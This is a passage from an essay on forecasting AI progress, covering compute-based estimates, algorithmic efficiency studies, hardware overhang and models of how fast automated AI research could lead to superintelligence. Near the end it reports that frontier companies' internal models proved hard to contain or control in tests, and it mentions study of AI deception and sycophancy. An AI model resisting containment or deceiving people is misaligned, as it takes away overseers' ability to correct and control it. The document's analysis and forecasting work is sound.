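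Moravec wrote in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that the arrival of intelligent machines was "paced by the growth of computing power". In a discussion published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computing power Moravec meant. If progress depended on the median researcher's computer, Hanson pointed out, the field could speed up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. The question turned out to be important because a few companies eventually concentrated enormous amounts of computing on a small number of projects, so they didn't have to wait for cheap machines.

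The inventor Ray Kurzweil tied his forecast to cheap computers. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he cautiously estimated that imitating the brain's functions would take 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and expected a computer of that speed to cost $1,000 by around 2020. He thought the software would take about a decade longer, and that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a human in conversation.

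The hardware Kurzweil predicted is late. At the end of 2026, a graphics card that costs about $2,000 does around 10¹⁴ calculations a second at ordinary precision, a hundredth of what he expected. At 1.3-fold growth a year, the gap would take another 18 years to close, though much of it disappears if one counts the low-precision arithmetic that AI mostly uses. Yet his date for AI looks reasonable or even too late. In a 2025 experiment with five-minute conversations, judges picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, although Kurzweil had a longer and harder test in mind. Companies could develop the software before a $1,000 computer was powerful enough because they were willing to pay far more than that for computing.

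### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, known as *Biological Anchors*, estimated the computing needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She spread her probability over several comparisons with biology.

Her lowest estimate, the lifetime anchor, is the computation a brain does while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for about a billion seconds, or 32 years, that comes to 10²⁴ operations. Her highest, the evolution anchor, is about 10⁴¹ operations. It covers the computation done by all animals from the first with neurons to modern humans, according to *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors*.

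Cotra gave most weight to the intermediate estimates, of roughly 10³⁰ operations or more. These assumed that engineers would train a network about as powerful as a brain, and that it would need as much data as artificial networks of that size seemed to need.

To turn these amounts into dates, she forecast how quickly hardware would get cheaper, how much companies would spend on one training run, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount of computing needed. The resulting median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

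Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected that the anchors had almost nothing to do with the question. He argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that the amount one needs is a poor guide to the other, and that the requirement depends on algorithms nobody has found yet. A defender can reply that large errors in the anchors change the forecast date relatively little, but an error as large as the gap between the lifetime and evolution anchors changes it a lot when growth is slow. Those two anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, which is about 42 years at a doubling time of nine months and 113 years at a doubling time of two years.

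The report's general approach has held up well. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander credits it with recognising that larger training runs would keep producing better AI, and with predicting the present boom. But its dates look late. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing required every two to three years, a roughly fourfold improvement over five years. The estimates discussed below suggest that algorithms improved about threefold a year, or more than 200-fold over five years. On that basis, the 2025 training run for Grok 4 would have needed about 10²⁹ operations with 2020 algorithms, already close to the bottom of the range she thought most likely.

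Training Grok 4 also took 500 times as much computation as the lifetime anchor, even without adjusting for better algorithms. Since no AI has yet transformed the world as the Industrial Revolution did, that anchor was evidently too low. We can't yet tell which of the other anchors is right.

### Trading hardware for software

These forecasts need a figure for R, but one may not exist, because better software can do the same work on less hardware. Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 27* illustrates this with indifference curves. Each curve joins the combinations of hardware and software that would play Go equally well. A programmer with a fast computer and a crude program might be on the same curve as one with a slow computer and a clever program.

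In the simplest version, performance depends on hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the software. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses this idea under the name "effective compute" and acknowledges that it is a simplification. If hardware doubles every D_H years and algorithms halve the requirement every D_S years, the wait becomes

years to wait = log₂(R / C) / (1/D_H + 1/D_S).

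With hardware doubling every nine months and the requirement halving every year, a millionfold gap closes in about 8.5 years instead of 15.

Chess shows how far software can replace hardware. *Measuring hardware overhang*, by a writer who posts as hippke, calculates that a recent version of the program Stockfish could match Deep Blue on a 486 personal computer from 1994. That computer runs at no more than about 10⁸ instructions per second, at least 30,000 times slower than Moravec's rating of Deep Blue. The computing power Deep Blue needed therefore depended on its designers' methods as much as on chess, which further weakens Moravec's use of it to check the estimate for the brain.

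Gains from software are large in other fields too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Grace's 2013 study of six fields, including chess, Go, factoring numbers and simulating physics. The study found that better algorithms had contributed between 50% and 100% as much to progress as better hardware.

Computing and better programs can probably substitute for each other only within limits. Some amount of computing must be too small for any program, and a bad enough program may gain almost nothing from a faster computer. The evolution anchor gives a rough idea of how much computing the least efficient method might need, since somebody with 10⁴¹ operations available could in principle search for intelligence much as evolution did, with little understanding of how intelligence works.

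### When the hardware is already there

If software arrives last, there may be a hardware overhang, meaning computing power that is available but that AI cannot yet use. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* points out that as soon as one powerful system existed, there could be many. If developers instead write the software while hardware is still expensive, they can run only a few copies at first.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPU AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, equal in computing power to about 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. If a human-level system needed ten H100s to run, those shipments alone could run 200,000 copies.

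Owners could switch the chips from weaker AI systems to a stronger one within days, so the chips need not be idle beforehand. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Sevilla finds that demand for the text AI models process appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, so few chips are likely to be idle.

Bostrom thought faster hardware progress was probably undesirable, partly because it would bring AI sooner and let people build it by brute force, with less understanding of how it worked. He also thought a larger hardware overhang would make the transition more sudden and give small projects, which might be less careful, a better chance.

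Some people draw the opposite lesson, that developers should race ahead so that software always uses whatever hardware exists and no overhang builds up. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this a bad argument because intelligence probably has threshold effects. Human brains evolved gradually from those of our ape ancestors, but the change had abrupt consequences. Using all the hardware all the time would therefore not guarantee a gradual transition.

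The case for racing also assumes that chip production would keep growing at the same pace if AI development slowed. If the amount of AI hardware kept growing at its recent rate of 3.3-fold a year, there would be about 11 times as much after a two-year pause. But chipmakers are expanding because AI companies keep buying chips, and those companies would order fewer during a pause that investors expected to last.

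### Whether better algorithms need more computing

Multiplying hardware gains by software gains assumes that the two improve independently. Several recent studies suggest that they don't, because some algorithms help much more on large computers.

Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms reduced the computing needed to train a language model of given quality 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.8-fold a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced this gain. They started with a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its modern components one at a time with older ones. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the changes they tested, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the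 transformer, together gave only a 7.9-fold gain at this small scale, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy target for prediction error to 29-fold at a harder one. This happens when the error of one design falls faster as computing increases. If X operations reduce the avoidable part of the error to aX^(−α) with the old design and bX^(−β) with the new one, the new design saves a factor proportional to

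X^(1 − α/β).

If α and β are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. If α is 70% of β, a millionfold increase in computing makes the saving about 63 times larger.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the training runs of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers accounted for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data accounted for another 3.7. Together these two scale-dependent changes made up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. Improvements that worked equally well at every scale contributed only a factor of about 2.6 in 11 years.

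The researchers extrapolated a long way, from models far smaller than any in commercial use to runs of about 10²² operations. When they varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain. But the researchers did not run experiments on better training data or study methods introduced after 2023, such as the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models.

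The researchers estimate that at 2017 computing levels, the transformer already reduced the computing needed by a factor of about 77, which is more than half of the 2023 total on the same logarithmic scale. Growth in computing then made the transformer more valuable. The 88% therefore does not mean that 88% of the progress would have vanished if computing budgets had stopped growing when transformers appeared.

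Direct evidence from leading models is still missing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes algorithmic progress that adds the same capability at every training budget from progress that adds more at large budgets. Telling the two apart would require comparing leading models trained at very different scales, which the paper leaves to future work.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, also divided inventions into those that mainly help large models and those that help at any scale. From published results, they estimated that the transformer reduced the compute needed 20- to 50-fold, while two scale-independent improvements each reduced it about 1.7-fold. They then trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Three methods classed as scale-independent together gave a 3.5-fold gain in the smaller model but only a 1.8-fold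 gain in the larger, which doesn't fit that label well.

Two methods that the researchers expected to need scale did worse than the baseline in the smaller model and nearly matched it in the larger, with reported gains of 0.93 and 0.96. This fits the theory, but the gains are puzzling. Both methods finished with a lower error than the baseline in the larger model, which by the study's definition should have given them a gain of at least 1. The experiment is weak evidence either way because it tested only two model sizes, about a factor of two apart.

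Inventing an algorithm may take far less computing than exploiting it. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in training two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing the experiments in each original paper used. Nine needed a negligible amount. The first transformer experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on hardware less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Researchers limited to eight H100s, or to the number of operations used to train the 2019 model GPT-2, could still have produced about half of the innovations.

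Barnett concludes that limits on computing alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, while Gundlach and colleagues think such limits might slow it substantially. The findings are compatible, because a small laboratory could invent something like the transformer without being able to get most of the benefit. It might not even recognize the invention's value, since such inventions can look unimpressive on a small model.

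Barnett's catalogue understates the computing needed for discovery, because it starts from ideas that worked and leaves out failed experiments and later tests at scale. The number of operations used per innovation also grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If that continued, the median would reach 10²⁴ operations in 2028, the same as Cotra's lifetime anchor. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses two models, which give opposite answers on whether more research effort can make up for scarce computing.

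These uncertainties make the pace of software progress hard to use in a forecast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates for training as a whole ranging from 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year. A forecaster could not assume that any of these rates would continue if growth in computing stopped.

### When AI brings the computing

For most of the history of computing, hardware got faster for reasons that had little to do with AI. Chipmakers developed graphics processors mainly for video games. In 2012 researchers used two gaming cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success began the deep learning boom. Its main methods dated from the 1980s. This period gives the best evidence that computing led to AI, because hardware improved whether or not AI did.

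Advances in AI now drive growth in computing power as well as result from it. After the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 produced a surge of orders for Nvidia's new H100, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that it had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI also found signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

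The companies that sell AI are paying for much of this expansion. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model. Better AI earns more revenue, the revenue buys more chips, and the chips train better AI. Suppose 1% more computing for training makes AI x% more capable, and 1% more capability raises revenue by y%. If companies expand their computing in proportion to revenue, this loop can sustain an acceleration by itself when

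x × y > 1.

If x is 0.5, for example, revenue would have to grow by more than 2% for each 1% gain in capability. A shortage of electricity, factories or capital could weaken the loop even if the AI kept improving.

A forecaster therefore can't treat the growth of computing as independent of progress in AI. If AI keeps improving, investors will pay for more chips, and the required amount of computing will arrive earlier than it would with a fixed doubling time. If AI disappoints, they will cut their orders, and computing will grow more slowly just when developers need more of it. Forecasts that hold the doubling time constant leave out both possibilities, so their range of dates is too narrow.

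The loop also makes the historical correlation between computing and AI look more like one-way causation than it is. Some recent computing capacity exists only because AI already worked well enough to attract the money to build it.

### How much computing can predict

There is a strong case that capable AI required advances in computing. Researchers knew how to train neural networks with backpropagation by the 1980s and had LSTMs by 1997, but neither produced capable language models on the computers of the time. Even the transformer needed much larger training runs than those of 2017 before it could do much expert work.

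Nobody has found a particular amount of computing that AI requires. As with the switching components in early computers, the precursor is a type of thing, in this case enough computing to run the algorithms that people have. The 486 that could have matched Deep Blue suggests that this amount can fall by several orders of magnitude once programmers know how to write better algorithms. A limit on hardware would therefore delay AI more reliably than it would prevent it.

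The evidence that AI follows computing after a predictable lag is much weaker. If Moravec was right that AI requires 10¹⁴ operations per second, the lag is already more than 20 years counting from the first supercomputer that fast, but only about four years counting from the first cheap graphics card that fast. Neither measurement explains why capable AI appeared when it did, because that depended on training runs that cost many millions of dollars and used a design from 2017.

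Computing is more useful for predicting the next few years of AI progress than for predicting when human-level AI will arrive. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, using ten times as much computing reduced the avoidable part of a transformer's prediction error by about 19%. Before paying to train a larger model, companies can use regularities like this to estimate how well it will predict text. But nobody knows what level of error would correspond to doing everything a skilled person can, or whether prediction error is the right measure. A forecaster can therefore know quite accurately when a training run of 10²⁹ operations will be affordable without knowing whether it will produce human-level AI.

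## From automated AI research to superintelligence

AI improves through research as well as through more computing power, and AI systems now do a growing share of that research. Many forecasters expect that once AI can do all of the research, superintelligence will follow within years or even months. They rarely call this a coupling, and speak instead of an "intelligence explosion" or of "takeoff", the period between full automation of AI research and superintelligence. But the claim has the same form as Bostrom's claim about applications, because anyone who owns an AI that can do AI research will find it hard to resist using it to build a better one.

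The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better ones, and Good expected the resulting intelligence explosion to leave people far behind. But his argument starts from a machine that is already superintelligent, and it doesn't show how long the step up from human level would take or why each improvement should come sooner than the last.

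More recent versions start with AI that only matches human researchers, and they attach dates. Forecasters can't get these dates from past cases, as they did the lag between fighters and airliners, because the AI itself would do much of the research that leads to superintelligence. Physicists, by contrast, had to do the research that led from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb. The lag to superintelligence depends on how good the AI is at research, so forecasters have had to build models to estimate it.

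### Milestones on the way

The best-known model accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. The scenario's timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing, according to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview with a co-author. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes that a superhuman coder appears in March 2027 and estimates what would follow if computing power for training stayed fixed.

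| Milestone | What the AI can do | Median date | Time to the next milestone with human researchers only | Speed-up of software research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the best human coder in AI research | March 2027 (assumed) | 15% chance of none, otherwise 4 years | 5× |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All the work of the best human AI researcher | July 2027 | 19 years | 25× |
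| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than any human | November 2027 | 95 years | 250× |
| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than any human | April 2028 | – | 2,000× |

The first two systems must also finish tasks 30 times faster than the best human, and the company must be able to run 30 copies for every human researcher it employs.

The human-only times add up to 118 years. The forecast divides this work by the speed-up to get about one year. For example, 19 years of human research would take nine months at a constant 25-fold speed-up and four weeks at a 250-fold one. If the speed-up rises steadily from 25 to 250 as the work proceeds, the same research takes about 3.6 months, close to the four months in the table.

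The human-only times are mostly guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland arrived at the four years by considering what a superhuman coder might lack. They gave a 25% chance that it would need only new training tasks, which people could build in about two years, and a 60% chance that it would need much more computing power or a scientific advance, which would take about five. The later times depended on how quickly research gets harder, which they inferred crudely from this first estimate, so an error in the first estimate carries over into the others.

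Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledged wide uncertainty. Their 80% range for the last human-only time is 2.4 years to a million years, and their range for the date of superintelligence is June 2027 to after 2100. Even if the median is right, a lag that could be anywhere from three months to more than 70 years is hardly "a predictable timing relationship".

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) came eight months after the group's earlier model and replaced it. It starts from an Automated Coder, which could replace a company's entire coding staff. The next stage depends on research taste, the ability to choose promising directions and experiments and to learn from the results. The model then goes through the two AI researcher milestones to AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to human-level AI, and finally to superintelligence. In this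 model, AI may surpass people at AI research before it matches them at everything else. The forecasters call their conversion from research ability to general ability very rough. This is an important weak point, because an AI that is excellent at improving AI may still need data or practice from the outside world to become better than any surgeon or diplomat.

With Lifland's assumptions, the new model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

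The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later update that year made the forecast lag to superintelligence somewhat longer, because the forecasters had previously ignored the time it takes to train a new model with each round of better software.

Other models give different lags, partly because they measure between different events. An earlier report for Open Philanthropy started from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and estimated that training AI to do all of them would take 10,000 times as much effective compute. Its median estimate for the time between the two was three years. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a simpler model with 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures Project's 33. METR's *A simpler AI timelines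 model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that changing one parameter of the larger model can move its forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter describes whether each doubling of the length of tasks AI can complete is easier than the last.

### What surveyed researchers expected

Surveys of AI experts have generally produced longer estimates of the lag than these models. Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked several groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 how soon superintelligence would follow human-level machine intelligence. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within 30. When AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers a similar question in 2022, the medians for the same periods were 10% and 60%.

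Both surveys predate ChatGPT. In a larger survey in 2023, AI Impacts asked instead about the argument that AI that did nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Slightly more than half of the respondents gave this argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct.

The 2023 survey is also a reason not to rely too heavily on such answers. The AI Futures Project points out that the median date was 2047 when researchers were asked about machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 when they were asked about full automation of every occupation. Since the wording moved their forecasts by 69 years, the researchers probably have no settled view of the gap between two such events.

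### Why the lag is so sensitive

Research gets harder as people use up the easier ideas, while better AI makes researchers more productive. The lag between automated AI research and superintelligence depends on which effect is stronger.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives an example in which AI researchers each write one paper a month. Suppose two papers contain enough ideas to double the number of researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run. One researcher needs two months to write them. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, the four researchers need 4.5 months, so progress slows down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in 1.5 months and progress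 speeds up.

The general case needs one number, r, the number of times that software capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If E is cumulative effort and S is capability, then

S ∝ Eʳ.

To double S, researchers must multiply E by 2^(1/r). Each successive doubling of capability therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. Suppose that AI does all the research and its speed rises in proportion to its capability. The work then goes twice as fast after each doubling, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of

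2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

If r is above 1, this factor is less than 1 and each doubling is faster than the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Five doublings (32-fold) | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.4 years | 1.7 years |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 1.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 years | 5 years |
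| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.9 years | 27 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 15.5 years | 512 years |

Nobody knows how many doublings separate a human-level AI researcher from superintelligence. If r is 2, the number hardly matters, because even unlimited doublings would take only 1.7 years in this model, though physical limits would eventually stop the process. If r is 0.7, going from five doublings to ten adds 22 years. Uncertainty about the distance to superintelligence therefore affects the forecast much more when r is below 1 than when it is above 1.

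The length of the first doubling also matters, because every later doubling time is a multiple of it. Forethought considers a first doubling of one month, reasoning that the first automated researchers would greatly outnumber human ones. With r at 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so capability still grows about 30-fold in less than a year, even though each doubling takes longer than the last.

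The AI Futures Project's two models differ mostly in this way. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed took about 30% less time than the last. In the median case of the model that replaced it, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if only research taste improved. In the formula above, r would be about 2 for the first model and about 0.8 for the second. But doublings still got faster in 38% of the new model's simulations, so the forecasters had not ruled out an explosion.

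### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Epoch AI did this for several fields in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* and related work. Forethought reports Epoch's central estimates as 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. The estimate for computer vision plausibly ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. If the first doubling took six months, five doublings would take between 1.3 and 3.6 years across that range.

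Language models are more relevant, but the data are poor. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) first measures research effort by the number of published papers, which gives a central estimate of r above 1. It also tries a measure based on OpenAI, whose spending on computing had grown about 3.7-fold a year and whose staff had grown about 2.3-fold. With computing given two-thirds of the weight, research inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, so r is just below 1 on this measure.

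Both measures leave out contributions from elsewhere, such as the ideas from computer vision used in language models and the ideas from universities used by OpenAI. Ho and Whitfill think academic research inputs have probably grown more slowly than those of the companies, in which case the true r would be higher than the OpenAI figures imply. But if better algorithms depend on larger training runs as much as Gundlach and colleagues estimated, some of the measured software progress would not have happened with a fixed amount of computing, and r would be lower in that situation, which is the one that matters here.

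The formula may also fail in an intelligence explosion. Economists developed it for whole economies, where research inputs grow by a few per cent a year, while an intelligence explosion would multiply those inputs many times over. The formula also treats a smarter AI as equivalent to more copies of the same AI. Ho and Whitfill remark that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. Making an AI smarter might be worth much more than running more copies of it, but nobody has measured how much more.

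The estimates are compatible with both acceleration and decline. They are good evidence against an r as low as 0.2, which would make the software loop unimportant, but a forecaster can't use them to decide whether to expect a lag of two years or twenty.

### Whether experiments need more computing power

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and testing requires chips. If the number of chips stays fixed, a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to such an explosion.

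The formula can accommodate the objection if doubling capability raises research speed by a factor of only 2^c, where c is between 0 and 1. Each doubling then takes

2^(1/r − c)

times as long as the last, and progress accelerates only if r × c is above 1. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two-thirds of research inputs, which leaves about one-third for c. Acceleration would then require an r above 3. With r at 1.4, each doubling would take 30% longer than the last instead of 18% less time, and five doublings would take 4.5 years instead of 1.7. This correction alone is enough to turn most of the estimated explosions into slowdowns.

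The correction assumes that c stays the same however many researchers there are. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested how far researchers can replace computing, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, researchers and computing are substitutes, so a company with enough researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. In their other model, which accounts for the growing size of the training runs that experiments have to inform, the two are complements. In that case, as they explain in *Estimating the substitutability between compute and cognitive labour*, a fixed stock of chips limits effective research effort, and additional AI researchers eventually contribute almost nothing.

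Data from four companies over 11 years can't settle the question, particularly since none of them ever had vastly more researchers than its chips could support. Which model is right depends on whether experiments on small AI systems reveal what will work on large ones. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, which suggests that they often don't. That favours the pessimistic model, though a very capable researcher might learn to predict effects of scale from small experiments.

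Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips could run more experiments each year. This helps only if useful experiments don't have to grow along with the best models. Lifland adds that companies with abundant AI labour could move to research that needs less computing. Neither reply removes the objection, but both are reasons to think c would be higher than present spending implies.

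The supply of chips won't be fixed in practice either. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the computing available to run AI grows about 2.5-fold a year and that AI uses it about 10 times more efficiently each year. If these trends continued until AI contributed as much research effort as people do, AI's contribution would grow at least 25-fold a year. Starting from 1 unit each, human and AI effort together would rise to at least 26 units in a year, whereas human effort alone has been growing by less than 5% a year. Superintelligence could therefore follow fairly quickly even if software alone can't sustain an explosion, as long as companies keep buying chips. But the calculation assumes that the rapid efficiency gains continue, which is much of what is disputed.

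### Whether some tasks resist automation

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* makes a related objection about the parts of research that AI doesn't speed up. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s).

If coding takes up half of a project's time and AI makes it 100 times faster, the project finishes only about twice as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed roughly this hundredfold speed-up in coding for their superhuman coder, and a fivefold speed-up overall. Faster coding alone could produce a fivefold speed-up only if coding took up about 81% of the time, so they also relied on researchers reorganising their projects once coding became much faster. For the later milestones, a 25-fold overall speed-up requires that work AI doesn't speed up take less than 4% of the original time, and a 2,000-fold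 speed-up requires less than 0.05%.

Part of this objection fails because a superhuman AI researcher is defined as one that can do everything the best human researcher does, so it never has to wait for a human to complete a task. But this definition also makes the milestone harder to reach. If one difficult skill takes an extra ten years to automate, the superhuman researcher arrives ten years later, and the lag from then to superintelligence might still be short. A forecaster who measured from the superhuman coder would find a long lag.

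Some delays would remain even if no people were involved. In a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argued that progress may depend on how well millions of virtual researchers can divide, coordinate and combine their work. Some discoveries also have to come before others, however many researchers are available.

Training also takes time. Suppose r is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, but no doubling can take less than three months because each needs a new training run. Five doublings then take 1.6 years instead of 1.4, but ten take 2.9 years instead of 1.7. Developers could use better algorithms to shorten their training runs, but that would leave less of the gain for making the models more capable. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters also allowed for unforeseen obstacles, giving a 25% chance that they would stretch the step from the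 Automated Coder to human-level AI to at least six months.

### How much research AI does now

Evidence from 2026 shows that AI speeds up coding at the leading companies, but not by how much. In an internal Anthropic survey in April, the typical answer was a fourfold speed-up, compared with 1.25-fold in a survey about seven months earlier. METR measured only a 1.04- to 1.2-fold speed-up, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, so the true figure is likely in between. Kokotajlo estimates that it is twofold.

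The AI Futures Project turns such figures into a date by assuming that the extra output due to AI (the speed-up minus one) doubles at a regular interval. Kokotajlo uses a doubling time of five months and expects an Automated Coder to correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. Starting from a twofold speed-up, the extra output has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months. Starting from Anthropic's fourfold figure it takes 13 months, and starting from METR's lowest figure it takes 44. Two other methods, based on revenue and on the length of tasks that AI can complete, gave similar dates. The agreement is only mildly reassuring because the same forecasters chose the inputs for all three methods.

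Records of finished work depend less on opinion. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex merged code that would have taken very high effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. The increase is substantial, but it comes from one project whose staff are unusually keen users of AI.

AI can also do some research from start to finish. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, a study of AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents could measure whether each method worked, which is when more attempts help most.

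Choosing what to work on seems harder to automate. In *TASTE*, also from August, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose between pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it. But the AI Futures Project cites unpublished results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. These findings could all be true if AI chooses well among experiments that soon give a clear result, but poorly among projects whose value takes years to emerge.

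The AI Futures Project expects an intelligence explosion to come mostly from better research taste. If taste lags well behind coding, companies will have an Automated Coder for some time before they have a superhuman researcher. In the meantime, they could still make rapid progress on problems with measurable results, which include much of the work of making models more efficient.

### Building a system and releasing it

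A company can build a more capable AI without releasing it. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely, and some were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

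A model withheld from customers can still do AI research, so progress toward superintelligence could continue inside the company. It could speed up if the company moved chips from serving customers to running experiments, but the lost revenue would tend to slow it by leaving less money for new chips.

Outsiders would also measure the wrong lag. If L is the time between building the two systems, and the company waits d_A before releasing the first and d_B before releasing the second, the public sees a lag of

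L + d_B − d_A.

Suppose a company builds an automated researcher in January 2028 and superintelligence in January 2029. If it releases the researcher after three months and the superintelligence after two years, the public sees a lag of two years and nine months, although the actual lag was one year. A forecaster who waits for the automated researcher's release as a warning might get only nine months' notice before superintelligence exists.

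Deciding not to build the next system is a different kind of restraint, and it would lengthen L itself. The AI Futures Project's forecasts now assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, so its lags don't include this possibility. If the chance of superintelligence within three years were 60% under that assumption, and there were a 25% chance that governments or companies would prevent it for at least that long, the overall chance would be 45%.

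AI development involves the same kind of rivalry that sped up the hydrogen bomb, so one company's restraint may achieve little if others carry on. *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation and not a prediction, therefore has the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Most of the technical objections, taken alone, would imply a shorter delay.
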